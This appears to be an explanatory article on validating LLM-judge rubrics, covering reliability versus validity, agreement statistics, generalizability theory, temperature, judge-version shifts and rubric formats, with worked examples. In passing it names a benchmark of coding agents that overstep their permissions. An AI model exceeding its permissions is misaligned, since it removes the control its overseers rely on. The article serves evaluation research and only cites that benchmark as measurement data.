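# Validating the rubrics of LLM judges: reliability, separate dimensions, ceiling effects and human ground truth

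## What LLM judges and rubrics are, and what it means to validate them

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare pieces of text, usually written by another language model. Some authors call it an autograder or autorater. Developers use judges when a task has no single right answer to check against, such as writing a summary, a legal argument or a reply to a customer. Older automatic metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference text, so a good paraphrase gets a lower score. Human raters do better but are slow and expensive. Validating a judge means gathering evidence on whether its scores measure what users think they measure.

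The practice spread quickly after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had six chatbots answer the 80 questions in the MT-Bench test, then asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Leaving out ties, it agreed with the people 85% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Because GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, it looked like a fair substitute for them. But the study measured only overall preference between two chat answers, with accuracy, relevance and creativity combined in a single vote.

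### From rubric to score table

A rubric is the set of written instructions that say what to score and what each score means. Each quality that it scores separately is a dimension, or criterion. Here is a short rubric with two dimensions, for replies to customers of an online shop:

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A false statement would lead the customer to a wrong action | A minor detail is false | Nothing is false |
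| Tone | Rude or dismissive | Polite but impersonal | Courteous, and responds to the customer's situation |

The judge receives the rubric inside a prompt such as this one:

> Below are a customer's question, the shop's help page on the subject, and a reply. Use the rubric to score the reply for accuracy and tone. Check accuracy only against the help page. Use 2 and 4 for cases that fall between the descriptions. For each dimension, give your reasons in one sentence, then a whole number from 1 to 5.

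Four replies then produce a table with one row per output and one column per dimension:

| Reply | Accuracy | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 2 |

Pointwise judging scores each output by itself, as here. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, whereas pointwise scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. According to the online primer *LLM-as-a-Judge / Autoraters*, pointwise judging is more common, largely because it is simpler and cheaper.

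The example is also analytic, meaning that it gives one score per dimension, while holistic scoring gives a single overall score. A single score can hide important differences. Replies B and D both average 3.5, but one is pleasant and misleading and the other is correct and rude. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, uses analytic rubrics by default and sends each dimension to the judge in a separate call. The separation is meant to limit halo, the tendency of a rater's scores on different dimensions to move together more than the outputs' real qualities warrant.

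Rubrics in use are often longer. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result to terminology. The dimension scores add up to a maximum of 100 raw points, which a conversion table turns into the 0–18 grades of German law exams, with a pass at 50 raw points. An error in the scores can change a conclusion at any step, from dimension to total to pass mark.

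### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are when the same judge, or another, scores the same output again. Validity is how well scores measure the quality that the rubric names. Suppose reply B promises a refund within 60 days, but the help page allows only 30. If a judge scores the reply's accuracy ten times and gives it a 5 each time, the scores are perfectly reliable for that reply, but all ten are wrong because the reply misstates the refund period.

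Real judges do this too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly (test–retest reliability of at least 0.95), but those verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first in the prompt. When every pair appears in both orders, each position should win half the time. The actual share differed from one half by 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

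*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that always returns the same verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading, and measures how close current judges come to that. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording, while others changed the correct verdict, for instance by extending a finding about one basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits were which. With cut-offs chosen to hold the judges' stability at 90% or more, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Scoring the same claims repeatedly would not have revealed this gap. The study tested one narrow quality, and the gap may be smaller for others.

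Agreement with people is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Chen and colleagues also trained simple predictors on only the surface form of paired answers. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Part of a judge's agreement with those votes could therefore come from length and layout alone.

Sometimes the judge is asked the wrong question, and using a different judge can't fix that. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment on cooperating AI agents that was meant to count the falsehoods they asserted. Under the judge's instructions, any contradicting statement counted, including an agent's report that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judges, scored in the original way, reproduced the same wrong measure, so their agreement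 with one another was not evidence that the measure was valid.

Not all authors distinguish reliability from validity. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, treats "judgment validity" as one of four components of reliability, so it helps to check what a paper measured before relying on its label.

### The agreement statistics

Most validation studies compare two sets of scores, one from the judge and one from people or from another run of the judge, and report a number for how well they match. The numbers usually reported measure different things.

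| Statistic | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (exact match) | Outputs with identical labels ÷ all outputs | Agreement by luck; the size of a miss |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is percent agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their label frequencies but labelled independently | The size and direction of a miss |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 1 − (mean squared gap between the raters' scores) / (mean squared gap expected by chance) | The direction of a miss |
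| Pearson correlation (r) | Covariance of the two columns ÷ product of their standard deviations | A constant offset; a stretched or squeezed scale |
| Spearman correlation (ρ) | Pearson correlation of the ranks | Everything except order |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Variance between outputs ÷ total variance | In its "consistency" form, a constant offset |

The blind spot of correlation is easy to produce. Take five outputs on a ten-point scale:

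| Output | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |

Pearson and Spearman correlation are both exactly 1, but percent agreement is zero because the judge scores every output two points too low. This constant severity doesn't affect the ranking, but with a pass mark of 6, people pass three outputs and the judge passes one. Quadratic-weighted kappa does penalize the difference. The mean squared gap is 4, compared with 8 expected by chance, so κ is 0.50.

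Published judges show milder versions of this, usually by being too lenient. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists whose correct verdicts were known in advance. Its totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.92, but it credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked and almost never missed an item that was there. Any pass mark applied to those totals would let too many answers through. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test of whether their kappa with people was similar to the kappa among people.

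Intraclass correlation can expose an offset, provided one computes two versions. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as a sum of the output's true level, the rater's constant bias and noise. Writing V for variance, the two versions are:

- ICC (agreement) = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(rater bias) + V(noise)]
- ICC (consistency) = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(noise)]

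In the table above, V(outputs) is 2.5, V(rater bias) is 2 and there is no noise, so consistency is 1.00 and agreement is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when they differ, because the gap indicates bias. If a paper reports "the ICC" without saying which one, readers can't tell whether it accounts for rater bias.

Both versions are also higher when the outputs vary more. For a judge whose noise has a variance of 0.5, consistency is 0.83 if the outputs have a true variance of 2.5, but 0.50 if they have a true variance of 0.5. Zhu demonstrated the effect on a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the set of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

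Percent agreement fails in a different place, on labels that are rare. Suppose people and a judge each check 100 outputs for safety violations:

| | Judge: violation | Judge: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| **People: violation** | 0 | 5 |
| **People: no violation** | 5 | 90 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 outputs. But each answers "no violation" 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The judge found none of the violations, despite the 90% agreement. If the labels had split evenly, with 45 agreements on each label and the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

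Kappa is unstable when a label is rare. If the judge had caught three of the five violations and raised two false alarms, agreement would have risen only to 96%, but kappa would have risen to 0.58. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports kappas near or below zero for some kinds of violation and attributes them largely to this effect. That may be right, but a useless judge could produce the same low kappa as an unlucky sample, and only the four cells of the table can help to tell them apart. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement beside the chance-corrected figures for the same reason.

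Kappa depends on the mix of labels, so Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* against comparing its values across studies except in broad terms. The warning applies to reviews such as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), where kappas ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, because differences in both the judges and the data contribute to that range.

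The treatment of ties can also distort comparisons between exact match and kappa. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report exact match of 0.79 to 0.85 but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to balanced labels inflating chance agreement, but the worked example shows that balance lowers it. A likelier reason for much of the gap is that their exact match excludes comparisons that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 figures support this explanation. After correction for the random-guess rates they give, GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties becomes 0.70, and its 66% agreement when ties are included becomes 0.49.

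Plain kappa is too crude for graded scales because it treats a miss by one step the same as a miss by four. Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses, which can be common. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on four graded dimensions of chatbot quality, it matched the reference label exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step 85% to 93% of the time.

No fixed value of any of these statistics makes a judge good enough. One common yardstick is the human agreement limit, which is how much people agree with one another on the same outputs. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled the same items, giving one kappa for each of the ten pairs of experts, and the paper compares the judge's kappa with the range of those ten values.

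### The questions a validation must answer

Zhu draws a useful line here. Scores from one judge under one prompt cannot separate the judge's errors from the peculiarities of the outputs, so any claim about the judge itself needs either trusted labels or a deliberate change in the conditions of scoring. The questions are these:

- Does the judge give the same output the same score when it scores it again?
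- Do the scores change when only the wording or layout of the rubric changes?
- Do the dimensions carry separate information, or does one general impression drive them all?
- Are the scores spread widely enough to tell a good output from a better one?
- Does the judge agree with other judges, and does it agree with people as well as people agree with one another?
- Were the people who supplied the reference ratings qualified, and did they work without seeing the judge's scores?
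- In which direction does the judge err, by how much, and does a conclusion survive correction for those errors?
- Does the evidence still hold once the judge model, the rubric or the kind of output has changed?

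## Repeated scoring: how stable a judge's scores are

The simplest check on reliability is to give a judge the same output under the same prompt many times and see how much its verdicts vary. They vary because a language model picks each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at 1, a common default, it draws from its full range of probabilities. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the judge's own majority verdict. Most of this instability came from a minority of pairs. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of pairs exceeded 20%. On average, it took 11 votes to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. Verdicts may vary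 less in ordinary use, because Yagubyan picked pairs of similar quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some reversals may come from position rather than chance.

Cached responses can make a judge look perfectly consistent. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that 99.8% of repeated calls at first returned byte-for-byte identical text, because the gateway that handled the calls was sending back saved copies. Anand noticed only because the logs included an identifier for each response.

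Even without caching, repeated calls to one judge under one prompt don't measure how another judge would have scored the same outputs. To measure that, several judges have to score every output several times each.

### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory is the standard way to analyse such data. Educational researchers developed it for exams that several people mark, and Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to human and model raters of a Chinese-language exam. The theory treats each score as a sum:

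score = overall mean + output + judge + (output × judge) + repetition

The output term is the signal. It measures how far an output's score is above or below those of the other outputs, averaged over all judges. The judge term measures severity. The output × judge interaction measures how much higher or lower a judge scores a particular output than the output and judge terms predict. The repetition term measures how much the score changes when the same judge scores the same output again.

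The complete table of scores gives an estimate of each term's variance. The spread of repeated scores within each output–judge pair gives V(repetition). Averaging the repetitions and subtracting each judge's mean and each output's mean leaves the interaction plus a little repetition noise, which the calculation then removes. After similar corrections, the spread of the judges' means gives the severity variance, and the spread of the outputs' means gives the signal variance. With only one score per pair, the interaction cannot be separated from the repetition noise.

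Dependability is the signal's share of the variance in the final score. For one judge whose k scores are averaged, it is:

φ(k) = V(output) / [V(output) + V(repetition)/k]

This formula takes the judge as given. If another judge could equally well have done the scoring, its severity and its particular tastes count as error too. For n judges who each score k times:

Φ(n, k) = V(output) / [V(output) + V(judge)/n + V(output × judge)/n + V(repetition)/(n × k)]

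When only the ranking of the outputs matters, V(judge) drops out, which gives the generalizability coefficient. The version with V(judge) corresponds to the "agreement" form of the intraclass correlation, and the version without it corresponds to the "consistency" form.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough study of this kind. It mainly used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which graders score from 0 to 200 on each of five competencies, for a total of up to 1000. Another 1,400 essays came from ASAP, an English corpus in which two trained raters scored each essay. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family scored each ENEM essay three times at temperature 0.7, and eleven of them did the same for ASAP. No scores were missing, which is hard to achieve with human raters,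 and all 110,571 calls cost about $460 in total. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, but the date is recorded in version control that the author runs, so outsiders cannot confirm it.

The judges differed widely in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. That is about 44 points per competency, more than one 40-point step on the scoring scale. Yet all twelve judges' correlations with the human scores lay between .47 and .56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would have missed almost all of the difference in severity.

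The human reference scores have weaknesses. Essay-correction websites supplied one score per essay, with no record of who gave it, so "189 points below people" means below those websites' standard. The gap between the judges doesn't depend on that standard. Noise in the human scores also lowers the correlations. On the ASAP essays, the best judges' scores correlated with one trained rater's at .51 to .69, while the second rater's correlated at .62 to .77. The two trained raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the score range or less, while those of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33%. A range over eleven judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

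Judges' severity also sometimes varied with the quality of the essay. On ENEM, judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is an artefact, because essays with very low human scores include many that the human grader scored too low by accident. A check that used the two ASAP raters to avoid this problem found the same compression of the score range on two of the four essay sets, none on a third and the reverse on the fourth.

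### What counts as error

The ENEM scores divide as follows. "Topic" here is the question that the students wrote about.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay (within a topic) | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge × topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |

If only repetition counts as error, a single score from one judge separates essays on the same topic with a dependability of 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or .88. If a change of judge counts as error too, the denominator also includes the judge, judge × topic and judge × essay variances, and dependability falls to 13,716 / 23,357, or .59. The typical error grows from 43 to 98 points. If the scores are used only to rank essays, differences in judges' severity cancel out and dependability is .72.

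The same components show what extra calls would buy:

| Scores averaged | Only repetition is error | A change of judge is error too |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | .88 | .59 |
| One judge, three times | .96 | .62 |
| One judge, without limit | 1.00 | .64 |
| Three judges, once each | .96 | .81 |

Three calls to one judge barely improve the second column, while the same three calls to three judges improve it a lot.

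Which column to use depends on the claim. Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial with simulated data, that the narrower column suits someone who treats one model as the instrument and claims nothing about other models. (On that reading, a judge's steady reactions to particular essays also count as signal, which would raise .88 to .90.) Anyone who claims simply that one essay is better than another needs the wider column. Kishore also includes the wording of the judge's prompt as a source of variance. In the simulation, repeated scores from one model and one wording agreed at a median of .93, but the generalizability coefficient was .74 when other models and wordings were taken into account. Five runs raised it only to .78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raised it to .88.

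Some scores are much less reliable than the essay scores. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) reports how seven models scored the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 company earnings calls on thirteen measures. On average, differences between the calls accounted for 34% of the variance, differences in the models' severity for 33% and the remainder for 32%. Each model scored each call once, so the remainder mixes interaction between model and call with noise. The share due to the calls ranged from 74% for sentiment to 4% for the proportion of specific words, such as names and dates. The models were bad at counting words, so they did poorly on a measure that one would expect to be easy. Averaging the seven models' scores gave a mean coefficient of .84 for ranking the calls but .72 for the level of the scores.

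These ratios also depend on how varied the outputs are, as Zhu's simulations showed for a related coefficient. Sunkavalli chose essays to cover the range of human scores, and a different mix would change how the variance is divided.

### Temperature

Much of the repetition noise in the essay audit came from the temperature setting. At a temperature of 0.7, nine of the twelve judges reached a dependability of .80 with one call when only repetition counted as error, and the other three needed two calls. When Sunkavalli rescored a subset of essays at temperature 0, repetition variance fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge, and the cheaper judges reached .90 to 1.00 with a single call. The judges' severity hardly changed, with no judge's average moving by more than 9 points out of 1000. A low temperature therefore makes a judge look more reliable without bringing its scores closer to those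 of other judges.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical scores, because the way a provider runs the model can still change the result. Norman and colleagues tested sixteen judges at temperature 0 and report a mean test–retest reliability of .943 on MT-Bench and .911 on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Repeatability measured on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones.

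### When the judge model changes

Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five:

| Change of judge | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

To rule out chance, Sunkavalli used a permutation test. It flips the sign of the score differences for randomly chosen essays, recomputes the five average shifts, and keeps the largest. Repeating this many times shows how big a shift chance alone can produce, and every real shift was bigger. If a school had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would have appeared to get worse by 133 points.

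All the judges ran on one hosted platform, so a shift could come from the model or from the software that serves it. Zhang and Yang (2026) removed that ambiguity in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by using fixed copies of open-weight models to score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 had an average close to Gemma 3's but scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, but they cover too few model pairs to show which direction is typical.

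Zhang and Yang also had each version score the proposals twice, so that the shifts between versions could be compared with the variation from rescoring. In all three families, rankings from two different versions agreed less than two rankings from the same version. The share of proposals in the top 30% that changed was 12 to 35 percentage points higher than rescoring alone would explain.

Some of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. Sunkavalli predicted that updates would shift severity but leave agreement with people intact, so a team watching only agreement would miss the change. But agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting the judges for severity would reorder a leaderboard of judges ranked by their agreement with people. The largest reversal was .029 in kappa, while chance could produce .107. The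 test was too weak to rule out reversals much smaller than .11. A prediction about halo passed narrowly, but the result reversed under a fairer comparison.

### How many items and judges a benchmark needs

So far the object of measurement has been a single output. Benchmarks compare systems, each averaged over many test items, and one might hope that more items would cure an unreliable judge. Anand's study shows why this works only up to a point. If the same judges score all systems on the same items, severity cancels and the error variance of a system's average is:

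V(error) = V(system × item)/items + V(system × judge)/judges + V(system × item × judge)/(items × judges) + V(repetition)/(items × judges × runs)

The second term measures how much judges differ in which systems they score leniently, and adding items doesn't reduce it. With one judge, the generalizability coefficient therefore approaches V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × judge)] as items are added, but can't exceed it.

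To measure these terms, Anand had nine judges score up to 42 systems three times per item on a 0–5 scale. The systems were 14 models, each under three prompt configurations. The items came from three public benchmarks and a set Anand had selected because systems scored differently on it. Six judges were current models. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older one and a duplicate run through another provider. Anand treats the six as the main panel, since nobody would choose the other three today.

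| Items from | Limit for one judge (six-judge panel) | Judges needed for .80 (six-judge panel) | Limit for one judge (all nine) | Judges needed for .80 (all nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .798 | 5 | .600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .829 | 3 | .706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | .918 | 1 | .792 | 2 |
| Selected items | .929 | 1 | .746 | 2 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 items and three runs. For MT-Bench, a single judge's reliability stays below .80 however many items are used, although the 95% interval for its limit (.68 to .87) includes values above that threshold. The results depend heavily on which judges are included, so a paper that reports a reliability figure without naming the pool of judges omits essential information.

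These limits apply to scores under one generic rubric. When the same judges scored the same systems on the same items using MT-Bench's own instructions and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. When four judges instead picked the better of two answers, the limit rose to .986, though that figure is based on only 11 systems. But pairwise judging also brought back position bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

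Anand then computed a noise floor, the smallest difference between two systems that counts as statistically significant. The formula is 1.96 × √(2 × V(error)). With one judge, one run and 30 items, the noise floor ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale, depending on the items. A true difference of that size would still go undetected about half the time.

Published improvements are mostly smaller. Anand collected 60 improvements from papers that used pointwise scores, and their median was 0.28 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale. Seventeen of these were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17. All of them fell below the floor of 0.54 for the benchmark's full 80 items. Of 53 improvements in win rate, 37 fell below the pairwise floor of roughly 10 percentage points.

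I would be careful with the pooled figures, because most of the 60 papers used their own tests, whose floors nobody has measured.

The MT-Bench comparison is firmer, though its floor comes from the nine-judge panel. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions lowered the floor only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 at 30 items. If the paper claims only that GPT-4 scores the new system higher, the judge is fixed and the floor is lower, but that claim is narrower than saying the system is better.

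The usual error bars don't show the problem because they reflect only the choice of items. Anand found that they understate the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, standard 95% intervals contained the right value less and less often as the data grew. More data narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias that comes from the particular judge and prompt.

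Using several judges needn't require more calls. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotated five judges through the MT-Bench questions. With five calls per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the best system in 51% of resamples, compared with 20% for the rotation. Anand's calculations also favour using several judges. For a budget of 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, the best plan was 30 items, four judges and one run, and a single run was best at every budget examined.

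### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging removes only the error that changes from call to call, which can be a small part of the total. After three runs per essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical distance from the human score (the root mean squared error) was 243 points, or about 59,000 when squared. Its average severity of 189 points accounts for about 35,700 of that squared error. The noise left after three runs accounts for about 600, if the model's repetition noise was average for the panel. In that case, unlimited repetition would reduce the typical error from 243 points to about 242.

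Sunkavalli also tested whether three runs would make any judge as accurate as a second trained rater. The best judge's error was larger than the gap between the two human raters on three of the four ASAP essay sets and smaller on the fourth.

Averaging over more judges reduces errors that differ between judges, but not errors they all share. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with expert ratings, Anand went from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items. The generalizability coefficient rose from .71 to .96, but the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from .60 to .71 and stopped improving well before the evaluation reached its full size.

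Kishore's simulation shows that repeated scoring can miss an error that all the judges share. Kishore made every simulated model, but none of the simulated human raters, favour long answers. Repeated scores still agreed closely, and the panel's average correlated with the human average at .88. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with answer length. The gap grew by 0.23 points, on a scale of 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length. Because all the models favoured the same answers, the formulas counted the bias as V(output), which made the scores look more dependable.

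## Experiments that change the rubric's format

To measure how much a score depends on the rubric's structure and wording, researchers change the rubric and have the same judge score the same outputs again. Repeated scoring can't measure this because it keeps the rubric fixed. Researchers have split rubrics into separate criteria, replaced scores with comparisons, renumbered scales and deliberately damaged the wording.

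### Making the comparison fair

The same judge models should score the same outputs under every format, and the formats should be compared by how closely those scores match human scores. The people who write the rubrics should not see the human scores, or they may fit the wording to the particular outputs in the test. Each comparison should change only one feature of the format. If a new version with a shorter scale, clearer wording and an added example does better, the team won't know which change to keep.

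With pass/fail verdicts, only the outputs on which two rubrics give different verdicts can show which rubric is better. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of checklists, therefore compares versions with the exact McNemar test, which uses only those outputs. Suppose two rubrics give different verdicts on 25 of 200 outputs, and human verdicts match the new rubric on 18 and the old one on 7. If both rubrics were equally likely to match the human verdict on these outputs, a split at least this uneven would occur 4.3% of the time. This is moderate evidence for the new rubric, which raises agreement with people by 5.5 percentage points.

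For every rubric, the same study reports the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. A stricter rubric can raise the second rate by failing more outputs of both kinds. The study also puts different versions of an output in separate batches, so the judge can't compare them.

The winning format then needs a second test on fresh outputs, because picking the highest score favors formats that got lucky. If a team tries ten equally good formats, and each format's measured agreement with people has an independent random error of 0.05, the best of the ten will look about 0.08 better than it really is.

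Teams without human scores often choose the format that judges apply most consistently. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use long-term memories, tested scales of five to ten points with three judges on 30 samples. It chose the five-point scale, on which the judges agreed most and their scores varied least. But exact agreement tends to fall as a scale gets more points, even if the scores are no worse. Two judges scoring at random would agree 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 10% of the time on a ten-point scale. Judges may also agree because they make the same mistake.

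### One overall score or many criteria

The largest direct comparison of formats comes from RAND, an American policy research organization. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** one call with the benchmark's own rubric, unchanged.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a language model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
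- **List of items:** the judge checks each required element in a separate call, answers yes or no, and the method adds up the points.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules, a persona for the grader and examples.
- **Prompt optimization:** a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce the judge's error on practice data.

The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all well behind the models available in late 2026. They scored 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialized biology questions, and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts had already scored all of them. The error measure was the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, divided by the length of the scale. Averaged over the five judges, the errors were:

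| Benchmark | Single rubric | Decomposition | List of items | Metaprompting | Prompt optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (PERSUADE) | .129 | .156 | – | .135 | .258 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | .119 | .257 | – | .454 | .205 |
| Biology answers (BioTAQ) | .168 | – | .146 | .182 | .215 |
| DNA orders (TwistDNA) | .058 | – | .092 | .117 | .190 |

On the essays' scale of 1 to 6, an error of .129 is about two thirds of a point. The single rubric did best on three of the four benchmarks, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. GPT-4.1 with the single rubric also came slightly closer to the experts' essay scores than three nonexpert graders did.

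Their main published figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares these judges with weaker models that used the same single-rubric prompt. The weaker models were GPT-4.1 nano for the DNA logs and Prometheus, a small model trained for grading, for the harmful requests. The figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of format, since measuring that requires keeping the judge the same. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, decomposition raised the error on harmful requests from .098 to .235, far more than chance would explain, but hardly changed the error on essays (.134 and .136).

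Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts rather than poor judgement. With metaprompting, four of the five judges had an error of .436 or .437 on harmful requests. With prompt optimization, four had an error of exactly .188 on the DNA logs. Different models rarely make errors of the same size unless they all give nearly every output the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimizer adapted to its practice data, which a language model had written, and then failed on real outputs. Testing the prompts on a few new outputs would have exposed the problem.

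Rao and Callison-Burch take the opposite view. Their framework, Autorubric, scores each criterion in a separate call to limit the halo effect. Developers can also use the separate verdicts to see which criteria the judge applies badly and what to fix. They tested the approach on chemistry exam answers that people had marked against 27 yes/no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% when given five marked answers as examples. In earlier work, a much smaller model trained on the task had reached 86.8%.

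In a second test, two judges checked reports from three AI research tools against 931 criteria. They ranked the tools in the same order, although they agreed on only 78.5% of the individual verdicts (κ = .53). These results show that criterion-by-criterion scoring can work, but not that it works better than a single rubric, because neither test included one.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because the tasks differ. A chemistry criterion names a fact that an answer either contains or lacks. The experts who graded the essays gave one overall score for the quality of the writing, so a judge that gives one overall score is grading the way they did. RAND's list of items is the method closest to Autorubric's, and it did best on the biology answers, whose rubrics list up to 22 required points. On those answers, the list reduced the error of the three smaller judges, most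 for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from .263 to .155), but slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA logs, the list did worse than the single rubric for all five judges.

Aggregation matters as well. When a rubric contains at least one positive criterion, Autorubric computes the total as:

score = (weights of the criteria met − penalties) / (sum of all positive weights), limited to the range 0 to 1

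Suppose the online shop's rubric gives 3 points for answering the question, 2 for naming the right help page and 1 for courtesy, and subtracts 2 for a false statement. A reply that earns all six points but misstates the refund period scores (6 − 2)/6, or .67. A person giving one overall score might give the same reply 0, because the false statement would cost the customer money. The judge marked every criterion correctly, so its accuracy per criterion is 100%, but its score is .67 away from the person's. Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test measured accuracy per criterion, while RAND measured distance from a person's score.

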